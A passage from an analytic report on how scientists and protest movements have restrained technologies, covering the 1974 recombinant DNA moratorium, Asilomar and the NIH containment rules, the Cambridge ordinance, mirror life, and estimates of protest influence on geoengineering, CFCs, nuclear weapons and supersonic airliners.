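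Opponents have gone back to court. Slovakia and a group led by German organic plant breeders are each challenging the regulation in the EU's courts, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026. In Britain, the High Court ruled in June 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully when it dropped compulsory labelling and traceability for gene-edited plants.

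## The recombinant DNA moratorium in the documents of those involved

Developers of genetically modified crops relied on the recombinant DNA technique, which some of its inventors had partly suspended twenty years earlier. To make recombinant DNA, a scientist cuts a piece of DNA from one organism and joins it to a carrier, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA). The carrier takes the piece into a host cell, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the piece every time it divides.

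The biologists who called for the halt could stop using the technique themselves, so they didn't need to occupy a site or persuade a minister. They left letters, drafts and memoirs, so we can follow their decisions more closely than those of most movements.

### The letter of July 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object. He feared that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might give people cancer if it carried the virus's genes. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the experiments involving bacteria, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

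By 1973 biologists could splice DNA from almost any two sources. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some researchers were by then requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up.

In July 1974 the eleven members of Berg's committee published a letter in the journal *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

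- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked scientists to carefully weigh plans to put animal DNA into bacteria, but not to stop such work. Most other work with recombinant DNA could continue. The letter also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international conference early the next year. It said the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there was little data on the hazards.

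### Why scientists observed the halt

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", which is hard to verify because anyone who broke it had good reason to keep quiet. But at least one scientist stopped work he had already begun. A month after the letter, Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, pledged in a 16-page memorandum to colleagues that he would give up experiments of the first type.

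Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974. The method was about a year old and depended on enzymes and plasmids that biologists obtained from one another. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed it, both signed the letter. A scientist who ignored the moratorium would have gained little, because unpublished work earns no credit and publishing it would have exposed him.

NIH funded most American recombinant DNA research and could withhold its money. It had no rules for this research in 1974, but researchers knew they would soon need its approval for their next grants.

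Many leading researchers also wanted the halt. They gave up little, because it covered only some experiments and they expected to review it within months. Far fewer might have agreed if Berg's committee had asked for an indefinite stop to all gene splicing. Even this narrow request annoyed some people, including Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in plasmids. He complained that the letter was pompous, partly because a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it look as though the committee had banned his long-standing research.

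### The Asilomar conference

The conference met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 molecular biologists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg decided whom to invite. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they published nothing until the conference was over.

The participants disagreed about almost every category of risk. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, urged his colleagues to breed bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists they could be sued if an experiment hurt someone. The organisers then stayed up writing a statement for a vote the next morning.

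A large majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Watson and Cohen, two of the eleven who had asked for the halt. Cohen said he could not support a text whose final wording he hadn't seen.

The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the main principle that containment should match the estimated risk. It sorts experiments into four levels, from minimal to high risk, and calls for stricter standards at first, which scientists could relax as they learned more. It keeps three kinds of work on hold: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

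The statement allowed most of the virus experiments deferred in 1974, but only with weakened bacteria that nobody had finished breeding, so those experiments remained on hold after the conference. The rules that ended the moratorium also covered more experiments than it had. They required special precautions for work with unsorted DNA from mammals, which the letter had only asked scientists to think about carefully.

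### How NIH matched containment to risk

NIH's advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the next day. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded from that day (NIH, 1976). In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977), Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, explains how they worked.

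Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* had two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks where staff showered before leaving. P3 required safety cabinets and lower air pressure than the rest of the building. The biological rating described the bacteria and the carriers used to insert DNA into them. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain. At EK2, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory, and EK3 required tests in animals to confirm this.

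The table gives the ratings for "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist put unsorted fragments of an organism's entire DNA into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
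| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The committee placed primates highest because their tissue was the most likely to contain viruses or genes that could affect people. A biologist who wanted to search human DNA for the insulin gene needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories, because NIH had not yet certified any bacteria as EK3. A researcher working with chickens needed P3 and EK2, but could lower either requirement by one step after purifying the wanted fragment to 99 per cent and showing that it contained no harmful genes.

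The two kinds of containment were meant to back each other up. If a technician swallowed 1,000 EK2 bacteria, the chance that even one would preserve the inserted DNA was about 1,000 in 100 million, or one in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture can hold some 10 trillion bacteria. If all of it escaped, at the same rate about 100,000 might survive, so the quantity of culture mattered as well as the source of the DNA.

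The guidelines still prohibited six kinds of work, including using DNA from the most dangerous microbes, making genes for powerful toxins and releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. British officials wrote similar guidelines that did not specifically prohibit anything. In the United States, companies that took no federal money could ignore the rules, although Singer expected most to comply.

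### The Cambridge moratorium

Some opponents thought scientists should not have made these decisions alone. Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several of its own biologists objected. The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH released the guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory (Cambridge Day, 2026).

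On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, later extended by three more months. It covered only work at P3 and P4. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), an account by radical scientists who opposed the research, complains that experiments already under way at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could continue. The scientists considered some of these as dangerous as the work the moratorium covered, and wanted a national moratorium on joining DNA from any organisms that do not exchange genes in nature. The city's moratorium therefore postponed planned work more than it interrupted existing research.

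The council also set up a review board. In his letter announcing its members, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had chosen ordinary residents (City of Cambridge, 1976). He expected that supporters and opponents of the research, if appointed, would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also doubted that he could find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. The members he appointed included a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would.

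In December the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under NIH's guidelines with some additions. The council made these law by a vote of nine to none. Vellucci had fought for a ban but voted for the law, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) was stricter than the federal rules in several ways. It required at least EK2 bacteria for every P3 experiment, whereas NIH accepted EK1 for some. Universities had to monitor their staff's intestines for escaped bacteria and include a local resident on their safety committees. The city banned any experiment for which NIH required stricter containment than P3 with EK2, which ruled out shotgun experiments with most human DNA. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory.

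The residents' board accepted most of the rules the scientists had written for themselves. The rules may have been reasonable, but Cambridge Day notes that the scientists in favour also presented the more polished argument. The opposition gained local enforcement. The council revived the board in 1980 to consider commercial production (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*) and later applied its rules to companies. The committee that enforces them still exists, and 130 companies now hold permits.

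Sam Lipson, who chairs that committee, says the city's clear rules helped attract the genetic engineering company Biogen in 1983. They may have, but Biogen also had reason to want to be near Harvard and MIT, since one of its founders, Walter Gilbert, was a Harvard professor.

### The federal bills

Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on recombinant DNA, but Congress did not. NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) records that a committee of federal agencies recommended legislation in March 1977. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate the research. The main bill in the House of Representatives would have extended NIH's rules to companies and limited the power of towns and states to set stricter ones.

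Scientists lobbied hard against strict controls, and they had new evidence. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that gene splicing was very unlikely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a cause of epidemics. Kennedy withdrew his support for his bill that autumn, and neither house passed a bill. The lobbyists used the new evidence, so its effect on Congress is hard to separate from that of the lobbying. NIH's guidelines also gave legislators a reason not to act, and a bill might have had a better chance of passing if scientists had written no rules of their own.

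### Delay or changed terms

NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Over the next few years it lowered the containment required for most experiments with the standard strain of *E. coli* and exempted many of them altogether. By then researchers had cloned many genes without any known harm to the public.

The first important commercial product was human insulin. Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to obtain the gene from human tissue, which required a P4 laboratory. Harvard had not built one, and the city's law would have prohibited the experiment there anyway. In September 1978 the group took its materials to Porton Down, a military research site in England, but the attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Scientists working with Genentech, a company founded in 1976, had just succeeded by assembling the gene from chemicals. The strict rules for human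 DNA did not apply to a gene made this way. American regulators approved the insulin in 1982.

The rules thus moved one experiment abroad and gave an advantage to a method that avoided natural human DNA. But Genentech's partners were already experts in making DNA chemically and might have chosen that method anyway.

The restrictions cannot have delayed insulin by more than about four years, the time between Berg's letter and the first human insulin made in bacteria. The delay was probably much shorter, because biologists were still developing quick ways to read and assemble DNA during those years. Nothing suggests that the restrictions permanently reduced the use of recombinant DNA. In research and medicine, they mainly changed the conditions under which it was used, delaying most work by months and experiments that needed P4 laboratories or weakened bacteria by perhaps a few years.

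The delay was longer for outdoor trials. After 1976, researchers receiving NIH money could not release modified organisms. NIH later made exceptions, and in 1983 it approved the release of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Campaigners sued, and in 1984 a judge blocked the trial because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. Companies and universities began such trials only in 1987. Opponents outside science had prolonged a restriction that scientists originally wrote.

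### The case against Asilomar

Critics objected at the time that scientists were setting rules for themselves. On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from members of Science for the People, including the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The members wanted the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decision, and did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

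The organisers also kept the agenda to laboratory hazards, leaving out biological weapons, the genetic alteration of people, and who would profit from the technology. A critique republished by the Center for Genetics and Society for the fiftieth anniversary calls the conference's reputation "near-mythic". It argues that the meeting's legacy was a model of scientific self-regulation, more than any particular rule.

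Leaving weapons off the agenda looks worse in hindsight. A Soviet delegate closed the conference by saying that politics need not divide scientists, but his government had recently begun a secret programme to develop biological weapons using genetic engineering. A voluntary halt among scientists who publish their results could not have stopped secret weapons research. It isn't clear that discussing weapons would have helped, since the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning biological weapons and pursued them anyway.

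Berg explained that the organisers left these subjects out deliberately, because they had only a few days and thought uses such as gene therapy were still remote. In a 2008 essay, he stressed that scientists had raised the alarm before politicians or journalists did. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, credit the conference with starting an exceptional period of public discussion of science policy. But much of the early public discussion took place in Cambridge and other towns where people were dissatisfied with what the scientists had decided.

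### What the participants' accounts can prove

The letter, the statement, the guidelines and the ordinance show what people asked for and when. Participants' recollections describe how they reached those decisions, including the lawyers' warnings and the late night that followed, but are less reliable on details. Fredrickson writes that Berg postponed a plan to put his hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, while the National Library of Medicine says Berg had never meant to do so. One reporter counted about four votes against the Asilomar statement, but Fredrickson names five opponents.

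Motives are harder to establish, because the people who wrote about Asilomar afterwards were often the ones who had organised it or enforced its rules. Berg later suggested that early caution may have helped the technology succeed by making the public less worried. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped to write the city's rules for companies, remembers instead that people took the scientists' pause as a sign that the work was dangerous. Both effects may have occurred, in different people or at different times.

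Memoirs also tend to leave out research that scientists gave up. Berg's committee warned in 1974 that some worthwhile experiments might be abandoned, but a scientist who moved to another subject had little reason to write about it.

### Mirror life

Other scientists have since tried the same tactic, and AI researchers who call for a pause often mention Asilomar. In February 2025 about 300 people met there for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers responded to the old criticisms by inviting people from outside science and putting biological weapons on the agenda. The participants produced separate appeals instead of one set of rules.

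One of their subjects was mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a December 2024 warning by 38 scientists that antibodies, antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not work against mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, crops and wildlife. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts to create them. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had previously worked towards making a mirror cell but gave it up, much as Berg had given up his experiment.

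This request is easier to follow than the one in 1974, because nobody is close to making a mirror organism. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to make one, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. The warning's effect is hard to measure because there would be no mirror bacteria in 2026 even without it. The clearest sign of its influence is that people who had been working towards mirror bacteria have stopped.

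The scientists now disagree about how much related research to restrict. Mirror versions of single proteins could make useful drugs because they last longer in the body, and other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Neither line of work requires making mirror life, but together their results could make it easier for someone else to do so. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, and noted that laboratories had already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

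Berg's committee could list two types of experiment to halt and expect to review the halt within a year. Opponents of mirror life, by contrast, want a lasting prohibition and have to decide how close researchers may get to making a living mirror cell. Some are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Policymakers were still at an early stage in November, when RAND, an American research organisation, published an introduction to mirror life for officials who might not have heard of it (Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*).

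## Collections of cases and estimates of protest influence

Some researchers have compared many technologies to look for patterns, which usually means studying each one only briefly. In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts and Charlie Harrison, who was on a summer research programme, each compiled such a collection to find out whether people could restrain AI.

### Three resisted temptations

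AI Impacts collects cases of "resisted technological temptations", in which someone gave up a valuable technology over drawbacks that would not directly affect them. The definition does not require a protest movement, and the drawbacks can include ethical objections or even risks that the decision-maker doesn't believe in. For example, a utility would qualify if it cancelled a reactor only because the neighbours feared radiation, but not if it did so to save money.

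Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has investigated three cases. The table follows AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main causes named |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that became national, accidents |
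| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid pandemic | Ethics boards that get blame for mistakes but little credit for successes |

AI Impacts also lists eleven plausible cases that it has not investigated, including airships, fracking, human genetic engineering and dietary restrictions. Some may not belong on the list, such as the use of nuclear explosions in construction. According to Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism*, the United States gave this up mainly because it was expensive and had little commercial value.

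In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by two months. It assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but it also puts the shortest possible preparation at eight months, which would have meant starting before anyone had identified the virus. If researchers had started in March 2020, they would have been ready in November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Ethics boards may well slow research, but in this case they probably did much less harm than the table suggests. AI Impacts also describes a quicker method, exposing volunteers directly to people who were ill, but calls its estimate for that method very speculative.

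No movement opposed these trials in 2020. Congress had created the ethics boards in 1974 after public anger over abusive experiments. The organised campaign during the pandemic supported the trials and found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part.

Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from all three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He thinks social norms are strongest when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence while a technology is new. He also argues that restricting deployment can hold back development, because producers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more.

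Suppose each doubling of total production cuts a technology's cost by 20 per cent. If opponents hold production to an eighth of what it would have been, producers miss three doublings, and each unit costs almost twice as much (1 / 0.8³ ≈ 1.95). The delay could cause a lasting reduction in deployment if a rival technology becomes cheaper in the meantime.

Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone was really tempted to act. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but AI Impacts estimates the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year. A government has much less reason to act if most of the benefit goes to other countries. The largest figures in the table therefore measure what the world may have lost, which could be a hundred times more than any decision-maker gave up.

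### Harrison's estimates

Harrison considered only technologies that met organised opposition, and included public advocacy as well as demonstrations. He estimated how many percentage points protests added to the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated influence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| British climate policies of 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering test | 30–60 |
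| Europe's halt to approvals of GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Arms treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

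These estimates are Harrison's own judgements after two to four hours of research on each case. He disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests, and he asked experts to correct him. He corrected his definition of influence after a reader objected, but he didn't explain whether he had also lowered the figures. Nobody can check such estimates against events the way they can check a weather forecast.

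A small difference doesn't necessarily mean that protest was unimportant. Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome with protests and p₀ the probability without them, and assume that protests never prevent the outcome. Once the outcome has happened, the chance that it depended on the protests is:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If protests raised the probability from 70 to 90 per cent, they account for 20 / 90, or about 22 per cent, of the final probability. If they raised it from 5 to 25 per cent, they account for 20 / 25, or 80 per cent. Harrison's measure is 20 points in both cases. Because he doesn't give the two probabilities separately, we can't tell whether his 10–30 points for Germany mean that protest made a likely decision a little more likely or made an unlikely one possible.

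### Geoengineering tests

In both collections, geoengineering means spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. No government has done this, so opponents have mostly fought experiments.

Researchers on Harvard's solar geoengineering project SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, planned to test their equipment on a balloon flight from Kiruna, Sweden, in June 2021. The balloon would not have released any particles, according to the Keutsch Group, the laboratory in charge. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) recounts that the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, learned of the plan that February from two campaign groups. On 24 February the council demanded that the flight be called off. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology could have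 catastrophic consequences and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami. Five weeks later, Harvard announced that it would postpone the flight, as Kahn and Levien (2021) reported in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*.

The timing is consistent with protest influence, but the advisory committee's recommendation is stronger evidence. Harvard's committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until it could consult the public there, including indigenous people, and the council had complained that this consultation was missing. Sources differ on who made the decision. The *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project* describes a joint decision by Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, while SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, a 2025 overview, attributes it to the Swedish government.

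Protest is a weaker explanation for the end of the whole project. The researchers had suspended their work by August 2023 and gave it up in March 2024. *An Update on SCoPEx*, Shaw and Stock's announcement for Harvard, gives no reason. Project leader Frank Keutsch told a reporter it was time for "other innovative research avenues", according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. The project had also struggled to find a company to launch its balloon. Harrison's 30–60 points seem reasonable for the Swedish flight, though he dates the Saami letter a year too late.

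SPICE, a British project, planned to pump 150 litres of water up a hose hanging from a balloon one kilometre above a field. The organisers postponed the test on 26 September 2011. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, published an open letter against it later that day, so the letter can't have caused the postponement. But Harrison reports that the organisers acted partly because they expected opposition.

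The organisers called off the test in May 2012. Matthew Watson, who led the project, explained why in a statement that appears in Carana's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012). He said that there were no international rules for such research, and that he had learned a year into the project that someone had already applied for a patent on the delivery method. Resolving these problems would have taken so long that the results would no longer have been useful. He didn't mention protest, and SRM360 concludes that protest did not end the test. However, if a delay was enough to make the test useless, the opposition the organisers feared in 2011 may have mattered more than Watson's statement suggests.

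Opponents stopped a third experiment in June 2024, when the city council of Alameda, California, ended a test in which scientists sprayed sea salt to study how to brighten clouds. A similar project at Australia's Great Barrier Reef went ahead after researchers got consent from the local Indigenous organisation.

These campaigns delayed field research but did not stop it permanently. In 2025 a British government agency began funding 22 projects with £56.8 million. Symes (2026) reports in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that by April 2026 one team was working on Arctic sea ice, another was continuing the reef experiments, and three outdoor experiments were still being planned. In September, Young (2026) reported in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the start-up had raised the money privately and hoped to sell to governments. Harrison expected universities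 to be more sensitive to public pressure than companies with large investments, so Stardust may be harder to stop than SCoPEx was.

Geoengineering has also met new opposition in American state legislatures. Many considered bills to ban or strictly regulate it between 2024 and 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). SRM360 notes that these bills often confuse geoengineering with "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory about aircraft.

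### CFCs in spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the idea, and in the late 1970s American regulators banned CFCs from most spray cans.

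Without the chemists' discovery, the campaigners would have had nothing to publicise. Spray cans were also the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because manufacturers could switch to cheaper gases or sell pumps and roll-on sticks. Many shoppers had stopped buying the cans before the ban. Regulators still allowed CFCs in refrigerators, where they were harder to replace.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Friends of the Earth organised a boycott in Britain, where the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. This helped governments to tighten the treaty in 1990, but *Efficacy of AI Activism* notes that the industry's interests were changing anyway, because DuPont, a major producer, had realised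 that it could profit from substitutes. The treaty was expected to bring the United States benefits of about $3.5 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, so the US government had good reason to sign even without protests.

Governments have since ended almost all production of CFCs. This is the most complete lasting reduction in either collection, yet Harrison gives protest only 1–10 points for the stricter treaty. The size of a reduction is therefore a poor guide to how much a movement contributed to it.

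### The Nuclear Freeze and Semipalatinsk

In the early 1980s the American Nuclear Freeze campaign called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Voters in nine states passed referendums supporting it, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution in support. President Ronald Reagan first suggested that the Soviet Union was manipulating the protesters, but later told them "I'm with you". In 1983 he talked privately of proposing to abolish nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue.

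The campaign did not win a freeze. The United States began to install new missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, and voters re-elected Reagan by a landslide the next year. The 1987 treaty that removed those missiles came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union. Its main term also resembled an offer Reagan had made in November 1981, before the American campaign reached its height. Large marches in Western Europe had preceded that offer, so protest may have influenced the treaty, but part of the credit would belong to the European movement. Harrison's low estimate for the treaties, 5–15 points, seems sensible.

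The movement against Soviet nuclear tests in Kazakhstan had a more direct effect. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov started the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement in February 1989, after radioactive gas leaked from underground tests at the Semipalatinsk site. *Efficacy of AI Activism* reports that the protests forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for that year. The last explosion there was in October 1989, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991.

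Nazarbayev credited the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, although he had reason to flatter it. He closed the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site just after a failed coup in Moscow, when the Soviet government was too weak to object. The coup can't explain why the explosions there stopped, because they had ended almost two years earlier. The Soviet military tested once more in 1990, at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, which suggests that opposition moved a little of the testing elsewhere before the whole programme ended.

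Harrison's 5–15 points for Kazakhstan refer to its decision to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited when the Soviet Union collapsed, not to nuclear testing. American diplomacy, money and technical help contributed greatly to that decision. The case that the movement influenced testing is far stronger, and his figure would understate that influence.

### Supersonic airliners

Harrison mentions supersonic airliners only in a footnote, but they show how a movement can influence a commercial product. In the 1960s the United States government paid Boeing to develop one, the 2707. Aircraft flying faster than sound create a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out how people would react to the booms, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them.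 More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups eventually lobbied Congress to end the programme. In March 1971 the Senate refused further funding by 51 votes to 46.

The vote was close enough that the lobbying could have decided it. But *Efficacy of AI Activism* suggests that the design's technical problems and quickly rising costs may have mattered more. Experience abroad supports this. The Soviet Union had no comparable movement, yet its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, carried passengers for only about seven months. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service.

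Opponents of supersonic airliners probably had a more lasting effect through regulation. In 1973 American regulators banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, but no airline could offer supersonic flights between New York and Los Angeles. The ban reduced the number of routes on which a supersonic airliner could make money. High fuel consumption would have limited sales anyway, especially after the oil crisis that began later in 1973.

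In January 2025 an American company, Boom, flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Donald Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and set noise standards instead. Strict standards would still keep out an aircraft as loud as the Boeing 2707, so the change could still be consistent with what the campaigners of 1971 wanted.

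### Juma and Bauer

*Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), by Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, covers cases from several centuries, including coffee, the printing press, margarine, tractors, recorded music and genetically modified salmon. Juma argued that people resist a technology mainly because they expect to lose something, such as income, status or a way of life.

The opponents in his cases were often rival producers. American dairy farmers delayed margarine for decades by lobbying. They persuaded Congress to tax it in 1886, and many states banned manufacturers from colouring it yellow like butter. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, and Wisconsin lifted the last state ban on yellow margarine in 1967, by which time Americans were eating more margarine than butter. Unionised American musicians stopped making most commercial recordings in 1942, and record companies eventually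 agreed to pay into a fund that hired musicians for live performances.

The social psychologist Martin Bauer edited *Resistance to new technology* (1995), which covers nuclear power, computing and biotechnology, and returned to all three in *Atoms, Bytes and Genes* (2015). He compares resistance to pain, which alerts a person that something is wrong but not how to fix it. He is therefore interested in how companies and governments respond, for instance by redesigning the technology.

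Computing is a useful comparison because it spread without meeting a movement as large as those against reactors or GM crops. But people could choose to buy a computer and see what it did for them, whereas they had little choice about living near a reactor. With only three technologies, Bauer could not separate the effect of resistance from the effect of such differences.

Juma and Bauer found many cases where the terms of a technology's deployment changed, while AI Impacts and Harrison mostly found cases where a technology was refused. They differ partly because they were looking for different things.

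### Why there is no success rate

One clear case is enough to refute the claim that people never turn down a valuable technology. Harrison was responding to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had written that proliferation is "the default" for technologies as widely useful as AI. Collections can also rule out supposed requirements for a movement's success. Europe's campaign against GM crops succeeded without a disaster involving the crops, so a movement doesn't always need one.

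These collections of cases can't show how often movements succeed, because nobody has counted all the campaigns, including the failures. Suppose 10 of 100 campaigns succeeded, and researchers hear about 9 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. Half of the cases they collect will be successes, although the true rate is 10 per cent. Harrison's selection makes this problem worse because he looked for cases in which protest might have been influential.

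*Efficacy of AI Activism* cites a 2022 study by Redden and colleagues that identified 61 automated decision systems that Western governments had cancelled, such as software for detecting benefit fraud. Protest was important in many of those cancellations. But we can't calculate how often protesters won without knowing how many systems met protests and survived, and a longer list of cancellations would not supply that number.

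The same gap makes it hard to learn why movements succeed. Accidents preceded several of the successes, but also many failures. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, yet farmers around the world kept using pesticides. To find out whether accidents help, researchers would have to compare campaigns that followed an accident with those that didn't, including failed ones.

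It is also unclear what should count as one case. Harrison gives one row each to a single balloon flight and the closure of Germany's entire nuclear industry. The cases are also not independent, since the ETC Group campaigned against both SPICE and SCoPEx and could apply lessons from the first campaign to the second.

A better estimate would have to start with campaigns chosen before anyone knew how they would end. Researchers could, for instance, take every anti-technology campaign that a small set of newspapers reported in a given year and follow each for several decades. This would miss campaigns too small for the newspapers to cover, but it would include many that failed.

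## Experiments and surveys on protest tactics

Psychologists can use small randomised experiments to compare tactics such as marching and occupying building sites, which historians can't do for the protests of the 1970s. Other researchers have surveyed people before and after real protests, or used the weather, which affects turnout, to separate the effect of a rally's size from that of the political mood that brought people to it.

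### Extreme protest and popular support

In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on "extreme" protest, meaning protest that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The participants, 3,399 in total according to the psychology website Psyciencia, read about activists who used either extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, or milder ones. In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five, they also supported its central cause less.

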